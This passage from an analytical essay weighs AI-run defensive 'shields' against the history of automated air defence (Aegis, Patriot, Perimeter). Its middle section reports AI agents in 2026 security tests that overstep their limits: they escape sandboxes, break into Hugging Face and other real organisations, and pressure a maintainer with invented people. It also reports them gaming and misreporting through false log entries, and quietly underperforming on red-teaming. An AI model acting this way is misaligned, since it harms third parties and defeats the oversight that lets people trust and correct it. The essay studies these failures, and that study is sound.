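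AI agents change that calculation. An attacker profits on average if the chance of success exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a success. Suppose a successful attack on a small firm is worth $1,000 to the attacker. If an attempt costs $5,000, the attacker loses money even if it is certain to work. If an agent can make the attempt for $2, attacking thousands of such firms is profitable even if only one attempt in 400 succeeds.

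Zhuo and colleagues don't think AI companies can prevent this by making their models refuse to help. Attackers can download open models and remove their safety training, or split an attack into steps that each look harmless. Since the attacks will come anyway, defenders should learn how they will work. An agent that tries to break in can show defenders which flaws an attacker could use and how the attacker would combine them, which a program that only lists flaws can't easily do.

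They propose tests that cover every stage of an attack, agents trained to find flaws in real software, and rules that confine offensive agents to audited practice networks called "cyber ranges". The lessons would then be used to build agents that can only defend.

The last step is the hardest to believe, because attack and defence rely on much of the same knowledge. The systems in DARPA's 2025 contest had to trigger a flaw to prove that they had found it, which is how an attack begins. Even a finished repair reveals something about the flaw, as exploit_agent showed by working backwards from published updates. An agent would therefore be "defensive-only" mainly because of the permissions its owners give it, and these would do little to restrain someone who stole it.

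It is also hard to keep an offensive tool in the right hands. ARTEX's developer said he had meant it for authorised security testing. He took it down in October 2026 after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid edition were still circulating. A practice network also has to contain its agents, and OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment in July.

Still, defenders who never practise attacking will learn about some weaknesses only when somebody uses them, which is why companies have for decades paid human experts to break into their systems. The drawback for a shield is that the system best able to protect a society would also know the most about how to attack it. Its owners would have to keep it from being copied as well as keep it aligned. Drexler's sealed laboratories have the same weakness.

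### When a wrong response can't be undone

Letting a machine act before a human approves is safer in computer security than in most fields, because mistakes are easier to catch and undo. Owners can reconnect a computer that was wrongly isolated, test a repair on a thousand copies, and restore lost files from a backup. A repair that works can reach every machine within hours. Defence against disease is slower because vaccines need trials and factories, and mistakes that kill people cannot be undone.

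The rule for quarantine becomes much stricter when mistakes do more damage. If a wrong response does as much damage as the threat would have done, the defender should act only when the threat is more likely real than not. If the wrong response is ten times as bad, the defender should be about 91 per cent sure that the threat is real. Wrongly releasing a countermeasure into rivers could easily be that bad if it turned out to kill something that people or crops depend on.

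Many biological threats also spread much more slowly than a computer worm. A respiratory virus that doubled every three days would need about seven weeks to go from one case to 75,000. People would have time to decide what to do, and their main problems would be detecting the virus early and having a remedy such as a vaccine. AI could help with both without any authority to act, as it could in finding and repairing software flaws.

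Some physical responses are nearly as easy to reverse as a quarantine. Software could delay a suspicious DNA order, ground a plane or close the gates between two reservoirs, and a person could review the decision an hour later. Such actions are good candidates for machine speed, though closing the gates would be wrong if a town downstream needed the water to fight a fire.

Missiles and armed drones are the hardest case because a defender may have only minutes or seconds to respond, and a mistaken shot at an airliner cannot be undone. Isolating a thousand uncompromised computers a year to stop two attacks is justified, but the same number of false alarms per attack stopped would be unacceptable if each one killed someone.

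## What happened when machines were given authority to fire

Armed forces have been automating their defences against aircraft and missiles since the Second World War. The Washington defence think tank CNAS (2021) traces the automation of American air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic attack. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defences that could fire by themselves while a person supervised.

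Three systems have especially useful histories. Aegis defends American warships, Patriot defends troops and cities on land, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter for nuclear retaliation. A person gave the order to fire in several of the worst errors, so these cases are evidence about human approval as well as automation.

### Aegis and Iran Air 655

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists it among the weapons that can select and attack targets under defined conditions. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes four settings for Aegis in his book *Army of None* (2018). In three, the computer does varying amounts of the work, but a person must order the shot. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that fits rules the crew entered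 beforehand, unless somebody stops it. The captain also controls a firing key.

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire and turned the key, so the shooting was not automatic. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the airliner's seven-minute flight.

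The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. A sailor checking radio identification codes saw one that Iranian F-14 fighters used and announced a possible F-14. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointing at the airfield while the airliner flew away from it. One officer said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby American ship judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

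As the aircraft came closer, a sailor repeatedly called out that it was descending towards the ship, but the tapes show that it climbed the whole way. The officer advising Rogers could have seen this on his own screen, but he didn't check, and the large displays shared by the senior officers couldn't show altitude. The ship was also turning so sharply to keep its one working gun on the gunboats that books fell off the desks. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit.

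Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Letting Aegis decide would not necessarily have saved the airliner, however, because the system couldn't tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that without the F-14 report the crew would still have labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". A system programmed to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would also have shot down the airliner. If the system had also required the aircraft to be descending, it would not have fired at the airliner or at an attacker that stayed level.

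The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't, given how little time was left. Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes when he decided to fire, and Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to make the decision.

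### The USS Gettysburg

The crew of the Vincennes had misread accurate data. In December 2024 the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, had faulty data. The Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement, had been firing drones and cruise missiles at American ships in the Red Sea, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook two American F/A-18s for missiles. The cruiser shot down one as it was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Both aviators ejected and survived. Another missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

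The Navy published its investigation a year later. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) explains that a combination of faults made the jets appear as "unknown" on the ship's screens. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives more detail. The system for identifying friendly aircraft kept failing, and the sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions between units had also dropped out repeatedly. A radar plane overhead had radar problems, and the ship had reduced its own radar coverage while its helicopter landed.

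The crew also had little practice with the group it was defending. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier, and its crew took no part in planning that day's air strikes. People called for a ceasefire, but the crew ignored the calls or didn't hear them. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders saw what was happening too late to use it. In a statement reported by Janes, the Navy also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members speaking up when they think something is wrong.

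The investigators still held the captain responsible, concluding that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy replaced him about a month after the shooting. But the identification fault affected other ships too. A Navy officer told reporters that it was "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since then.

A person who approves each shot needs both time and evidence from another source to catch a machine's mistake. The Gettysburg's captain had less evidence than he thought. There was enough evidence in the room for Rogers to doubt the F-14 report, but the people he relied on relayed that evidence to him incorrectly.

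### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, described in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

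Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A defender in a nuclear war can accept a high risk of mistakes, but Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. In early studies, Hawley found that Patriot's rules were "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews needed it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi missiles arrived too fast for them to handle each step. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army came home confident. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but the Army didn't act on it.

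During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the three people aboard. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, which Patriot crews were allowed to shoot in self-defence.

In response, commanders took the sensible precaution of keeping the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. Then interference with a radar produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, one fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

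The precaution had changed the meaning of an ordinary order, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. But the board found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries often had poor connections to other units, so a crew could be very isolated. And the system ran largely automatically, with operators trained to trust its software,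 which would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky with many friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board also counted a third incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Defenders that don't share information can endanger each other, which is a concern for any shield with several owners.

### Why people supervise automation badly

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement. Hawley agreed operators mattered but doubted ordinary crews could do the job. The general who asked him to study the shootings described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

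Automation takes away the practice that operators need to step in. Operators who control each engagement already know roughly what is happening in the sky when something goes wrong, while those who only watch have to work it out and have probably lost some skill. Long periods without errors make this worse, because operators come to believe the system is always right and stop checking. Hawley argued that such jobs often need more training than manual control, since the operator has to understand how the machine makes its decisions. But the Army had cut Patriot crews' training and experience after 1991, and its training emphasised fixed drills.

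Hawley concluded that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The rules may give the crew a veto, but nobody in the crew can tell when to use it. He thought officials sometimes satisfied the requirement for human control with little more than a "warm body" at the console.

Hawley thought that too little trust in automation could be as harmful as too much, and that an attack by many missiles at once would overwhelm operators who insisted on checking everything. He wanted crews to learn from difficult cases that the system tends to get wrong, and he wanted engineers to test designs with skilled operators while changes were still cheap. The Army has since taught crews that Patriot can be mistaken and how to question its classifications, but similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly during unscripted events.

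Americans for Responsible Innovation puts even more weight on design, arguing that the conditions for useful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, the US policy on such weapons, requires clear feedback about a system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display warning the officer that readying the launchers would make them fire might have saved the F/A-18. Better feedback would have done less for the Tornado, because the system had misclassified the aircraft even though its own status was clear.

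### When most alarms are false

Supervisors also have a hard job because real threats are rare. Suppose a radar tracks 100,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile, and the system flags 99 per cent of the hostile objects and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real.

The table shows the share of alarms that are real when the system still recognises 99 per cent of threats.

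| Hostile objects | 1 false alarm per 100 harmless objects | 1 per 10,000 | 1 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

Patriot shot down two aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in 20,500, which is much better than one error in 100. But it engaged only nine real missiles, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable. Patriot's software could have been extremely accurate by ordinary measures and still fired a large share of its shots at the wrong targets.

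Whether such a rate is tolerable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Course slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the toll at possibly thousands of deaths for missing an Iraqi missile and fewer than ten for shooting down a friendly aircraft. If we take 1,000 and ten, the rule for isolating computers justifies firing whenever the chance that the threat is real exceeds about 1 per cent, so a 9 per cent chance would be enough. This is probably part of the reason crews kept using automatic mode despite problems with the radar, a question raised in the slides. The high figure depends on the missile carrying something like a chemical warhead, which none of them did.

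The same rule is much more restrictive for an airliner. A year before the Vincennes shot down flight 655, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark. If Rogers had expected to lose 37 people to an attack and known that the aircraft would be carrying 290 if it was an airliner, the rule would have required him to be about 89 per cent sure that it was attacking before he fired. A captain whose first duty is to defend his ship might not weigh lives this way, and Rogers didn't believe he was choosing between 37 deaths and 290.

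Experience can also give people the wrong base rate. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf made 150 radio challenges to aircraft, only two of them to commercial flights. A crew could easily have concluded that an aircraft worth challenging was almost certainly military. But a military aircraft wasn't necessarily attacking, and Iran's air force had made its last confirmed attack on shipping five months earlier. More than a thousand commercial flights crossed the area every week.

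### Perimeter and Petrov

The Soviet Union developed a system for use if nobody was left to give an order. Valery Yarynich, a former officer in the Soviet rocket forces who worked on the system, described it in his book *C3* (2003), and the American journalist David Hoffman drew on his knowledge for *The Dead Hand* (2009). Their accounts rely heavily on a few insiders, so some details are uncertain.

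Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they could order a response. According to Hoffman, designers considered a system called the Dead Hand, in which computers would launch Soviet missiles without human involvement. The Soviet military chose a version called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985 and kept people involved at two points.

Senior leaders had to authorise Perimeter first, during a crisis. Sensors would then look for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and got no answer, the authority to retaliate would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They would launch rockets that flew across the country and transmitted firing orders to the nuclear missiles below. Those missiles would take off without any action by their own crews.

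Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed him. Relieving a leader of the pressure to decide within minutes is a good reason to give a machine authority. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to deter an attack.

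Perimeter also required evidence of both nuclear explosions across the country and the loss of the high command. This is very strong evidence. Sunlight can trigger a false missile warning, but a false detection of both these events is much less likely. A defensive shield usually can't wait for evidence that strong, because by then the harm it was meant to prevent has already happened.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the centre that monitored the system's satellites, had no power to launch anything. His job was to pass the warning to commanders who had very little time to respond, and he told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches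 either. Investigators later blamed the error on sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Petrov's first reason resembles Drexler's rule that a missile shield should respond only to a massive launch. A machine following that rule would also have ignored the five reported missiles, but it would have done the same if they had been real, and Petrov later said he had not been sure whether they were. His other reasons are harder to write into a rule because they came from knowing how the system had been built. He was an engineer who had helped write its instructions, so he had the kind of expertise that Hawley found lacking in Patriot crews.

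### From a battery to a civilization

A civilizational shield would probably have these problems for much longer. Patriot was used for about 30 days during the invasion of Iraq, while a shield might run for decades. At two wrongful shootings every 30 days, there would be about 240 in ten years, although a shield might face fewer confusing situations in peacetime. Its supervisors would also have to stay alert through years in which nothing happened. Few people could do that, so a veto would be more useful on rare, slow decisions, such as whether to allow a new kind of countermeasure, than on each action.

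A shield may also be unable to recognize friends. Aircraft can carry equipment that identifies them, though it failed in 2003 and in 2024. Harmless bacteria have no equivalent. If one particle in a million is dangerous, even a detector that makes only one false alarm per million harmless particles will be wrong in about half of its alarms. The shield would need a slower confirming test before it did anything irreversible, which would use up some of the time automation was meant to save.

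Patriot and Aegis also look mainly for kinds of threat that their designers knew about, such as ballistic missiles and aircraft, and Patriot still misclassified a Tornado. A shield against new pathogens or machines would have to act on things that fit no category. A narrow rule would miss many of them, while a broad one would treat unknown things as hostile, as the Vincennes's crew did when it labeled an airliner "unidentified assumed hostile".

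Commanders could withdraw a military system's authority to fire, a safeguard that a planetary shield might lack. After the F/A-18 shooting, the US Air Force barred Patriot from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence, and Patriot launched nothing more during the invasion. Coalition forces could accept this restriction because no more Iraqi missiles came and they had plenty of other weapons. People might not dare to switch off a shield that was their only defence against something that doubled every hour, and under some of the proposals nobody would be able to.

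The comparison is least reliable for AI, because the software in these weapons was very simple by today's standards. A modern AI system might have prevented the Vincennes disaster without any authority to fire. It could have warned Rogers that the aircraft was climbing while his crew told him it was descending, and used the flight schedule already in the room to point out that a scheduled flight from the same airfield was late. Such a system would still have made mistakes, and a crew used to it being right might have stopped checking it.

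A more capable system could also fail by working around its restrictions. Aegis and Patriot could not do this because they had no goals beyond the current engagement and no ability to plan. During the Vincennes engagement, one of the ship's close-range guns was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, and it had no way to override that setting. A shield run by AI agents would need a hold-fire setting that works even on a system that can look for ways around it.

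## Do AI agents stay within the task they are given?

Unlike Aegis and Patriot, AI agents can look for ways around their restrictions. In 2026 some broke into systems that nobody had told them to touch, mostly while developers or government testers were measuring their hacking ability. These cases are the most direct evidence available on whether a capable AI defender would keep to its mandate, though nearly all the agents had offensive tasks.

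### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards that protect its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found ways to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. About a week later, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

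Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

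OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them took no part in the attack, though perhaps only because they never came across the board. Of 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

### Why the agents joined

The agents were trying to pass their test, and many had been given an impossible task. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's makers that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

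Most of the agents already had the right flag, because they had worked out how the test generated it. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they hoped to find out from Hugging Face how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. METR used an AI model to sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classed 97 of them as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as helping their peers.

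Many agents recognised that they were out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took this as authorisation. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six. None went through with it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that there was no user to tell.

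This is a problem for building a shield from bounded services. Each agent had one task, a limited budget and a definite end, which is close to what Drexler meant by a service. But agents nearing the end of their budgets left their findings for others, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so the project outlasted the agents that began it. OpenAI had also intended to keep the agents apart. In the six-service shield, the design service is safe largely because nothing connects it to the tanks, and that protection fails if capable services can create their own connections.

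In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents also added false entries about what an agent had done, all of them apparently small trials. These were mainly meant to fool the automatic scorer, and METR found only weak signs of attempts to hide from people. Still, a shield's owners should keep their record of its actions where the shield can't reach it.

METR's findings are less certain than its counts make them appear. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though copies of that model had joined the attack. They said they could not rule out that their AI assistants had deceived them, so the guardian regress applied to the investigation too.

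In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such warnings. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first sighting. It also found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded it.

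### Tests that reached real people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem later that month. It was comparing seven models on two simulated networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the filters that block hacking and deliberately allowed internet access so the agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs.

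Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, most of them in one sustained effort. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said several cases came close to causing it.

Some runs had a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going outside its task. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't explain every case. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but did not explain how the agents could use their open internet access. It is also unclear when, or whether, the agents understood that the people were real.

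In July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests, after a misconfiguration left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

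### How often agents overstep

These incidents came to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how often agents exceed their task. Several tests do measure this, but their results vary widely. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time in AISI's security tests, and that many denied it afterwards. Cheating meant taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden.

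In September AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, before its public release. This time another AI system simulated the whole internet, so nothing real was at risk, and AISI again switched off the filters. It counted how often a model completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. OpenAI had published its own test, which the security company Socket describes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

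| Test | What counted as overstepping | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's security tests | Trying an out-of-scope or forbidden action | 12.6% | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% |
| AISI's runs with live internet | Unsanctioned action on the internet | 3% (1 of 35 runs) | Mythos 5, 21% (9 of 43 runs) |
| AISI's simulation | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% |
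| OpenAI's test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |

The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol varies from 3 to 48 per cent depending on the test. Astra looks much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but much more dangerous in AISI's simulation. Both results could be right, because completing a supply-chain attack takes skill and a more capable model may succeed where a weaker one tries and fails. However, AISI also found that Astra attempted a wider range of unsanctioned actions more often. The scenario was also provocative. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra proposed the attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts.

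Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older OpenAI models in the simulation never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

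Developers' own ratings need to be read with both the frequency and the severity of overstepping in mind. In Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, OpenAI says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, citing a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI also gave the model a "Critical" rating for hacking ability, the first time it had given that rating. Both assessments can be accurate. If overstepping becomes ten times rarer but each case does 20 times as much damage, the expected damage doubles.

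Newer models don't necessarily stay within their tasks more reliably than older ones. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI caught the problem before release, but the model's direct predecessor had scored 0 per cent on the company's own measure of overstepping.

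### What kept agents in bounds

In AISI's live-internet tests, 112 of 122 runs stayed within bounds, including all 44 by the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few runs, though, those five models could still have a combined incident rate of up to about 7 per cent.

Some agents stopped when they saw what was going on. OpenAI quotes one that read the message board, called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as manipulation. One agent kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. METR concluded that such scruples rarely limited what the agents did.

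Ordinary safeguards seem to have had a much larger effect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring system, in which AI reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. These results are good, but OpenAI got them after it knew what to look for.

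Monitoring has been less effective against an agent that quietly does too little. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported in November that Astra had underperformed on safety research such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. If defenders need to practise attacking, an agent that secretly holds back would leave flaws for somebody else to find. It would also stay within its permissions, so a test that only counts oversteps would not detect the problem.

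People stopped some of the worst actions. A maintainer rejected the malicious code in the AISI case, and AISI's staff shut down every run within an hour of a security alert. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is a sensible rule for a laboratory, where a pause means lost time and money. But pausing a shield would leave people undefended, and an attacker could trigger alerts to force a pause.

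### What would be different for a defender

A defender would have some advantages over the agents in these tests. Its owners would keep the safeguards on, describe its mandate carefully and give it someone to contact. The July agents had none of these, and Astra's requests for permission suggest that newer agents may contact someone if they can. But a person has to answer, because an automatic reply during the night shift could have the same effect as the one in AISI's simulation.

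Some defensive tasks are also impossible. Suppose the hospital's agent has to keep a worm out, but the worm keeps coming back from a supplier's computer that the agent has no authority to touch. The agent could report that it can't finish the job, or it could break into the supplier's computer and remove the worm there. The July agents faced a similar choice when they got stuck, and hundreds chose to break in. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise a broken task and ask for clarification or stop, which should help if the training carries over to defence.

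The risk also depends on an agent's permissions. The agents in OpenAI's test had to break out of a sandbox before they could do much harm, and their attempts left traces that a monitor could catch. An AI defender with administrator access could exceed its mandate by running an ordinary command on the wrong machine, and its owners might not notice until the damage was done.

A shield would also run all the time, so even rare oversteps would add up. As an illustration, if its agents overstepped as often as those in AISI's live-internet runs, about once in 12, and normal safeguards cut this a hundredfold, they would overstep about once in 1,200 difficult cases. A shield that handled 100 such cases a day would overstep about 30 times a year, and a monitor that caught 95 per cent of those would miss one or two. Most alarms would be routine and would put no pressure on the agent, so the true figure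 might be much lower. It might also be higher, because attackers would try to make the agents overstep.

In the July tests, one agent obeyed a stranger's "GO" even though nobody was trying to mislead the agents. An attacker could forge orders, invent emergencies, or hide instructions in files that a defender has to read (prompt injection). OpenAI says that Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to take destructive actions in workplace settings. A company can measure this resistance against the tricks its testers know, but an attacker will keep looking for new ones.

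### What nobody has measured

A shield's owners would most need to know how an agent with a defensive mandate and real authority behaves over months, and none of these tests measured that. METR's investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

The newest results are a better measure of attackers than of defenders. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had automated protection software but no people or AI agents responding to the intrusion. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that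 the test didn't show a model could evade a capable security team.

Testers could put a defending agent into a network like that one and run it for months against AI attackers. The tests could include forged orders, problems the agent can't solve within its mandate, and easy solutions outside that mandate. Testers would need to count misses, false alarms and oversteps separately, since an agent can improve on one by getting worse at another.

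To be 95 per cent confident that an agent oversteps in fewer than one in 10,000 difficult cases, testers would need about 30,000 such cases without a failure. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's network cost $168, so 30,000 runs at that price would cost about $5 million, far less than a shield. It would probably be harder to build a replica that the agent could not tell from a real network, and to repeat the work each time the owners upgraded the agent.

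## Can a protective AI's powers be limited by proof?

Thirty thousand successful tests would show that an agent rarely oversteps in cases like those tested, but an attacker will look for a case the testers left out. A mathematical proof can cover every case that fits its assumptions. Some researchers therefore want to write an AI's mandate in mathematics and put a gatekeeper between the AI and the world, a component that allows an action only if it meets a stated safety condition. The AI's owners would then need to trust only the gatekeeper, however capable, careless or hostile the AI was.

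### What a guarantee consists of

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that come with a numerical guarantee of this kind. Building one requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of what happens when the AI acts. It must include every effect that matters to the safety rule, and where its builders are unsure, it should allow for more than they expect. Some uncertain events have known odds, such as rain tomorrow. When the odds are unknown, the model lists what might happen, and the rule must hold for everything on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues would handle human behaviour with such a list, because a model that predicted it accurately would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

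The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the example of an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Setting that limit is a political choice, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to take part in it.

The verifier has to show that the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows. In the strongest version, it produces a proof certificate, a record of the argument that a much simpler program can check. That program may need only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so a weak guard can end the guardian regress.

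Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would give. World models range from none at all, through learned neural-network simulators that nobody can interpret, to models derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to follow. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels give a strong guarantee, and even a flawless proof gives a poor guarantee if the world model is poor.

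Guarantees also weaken with time. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>

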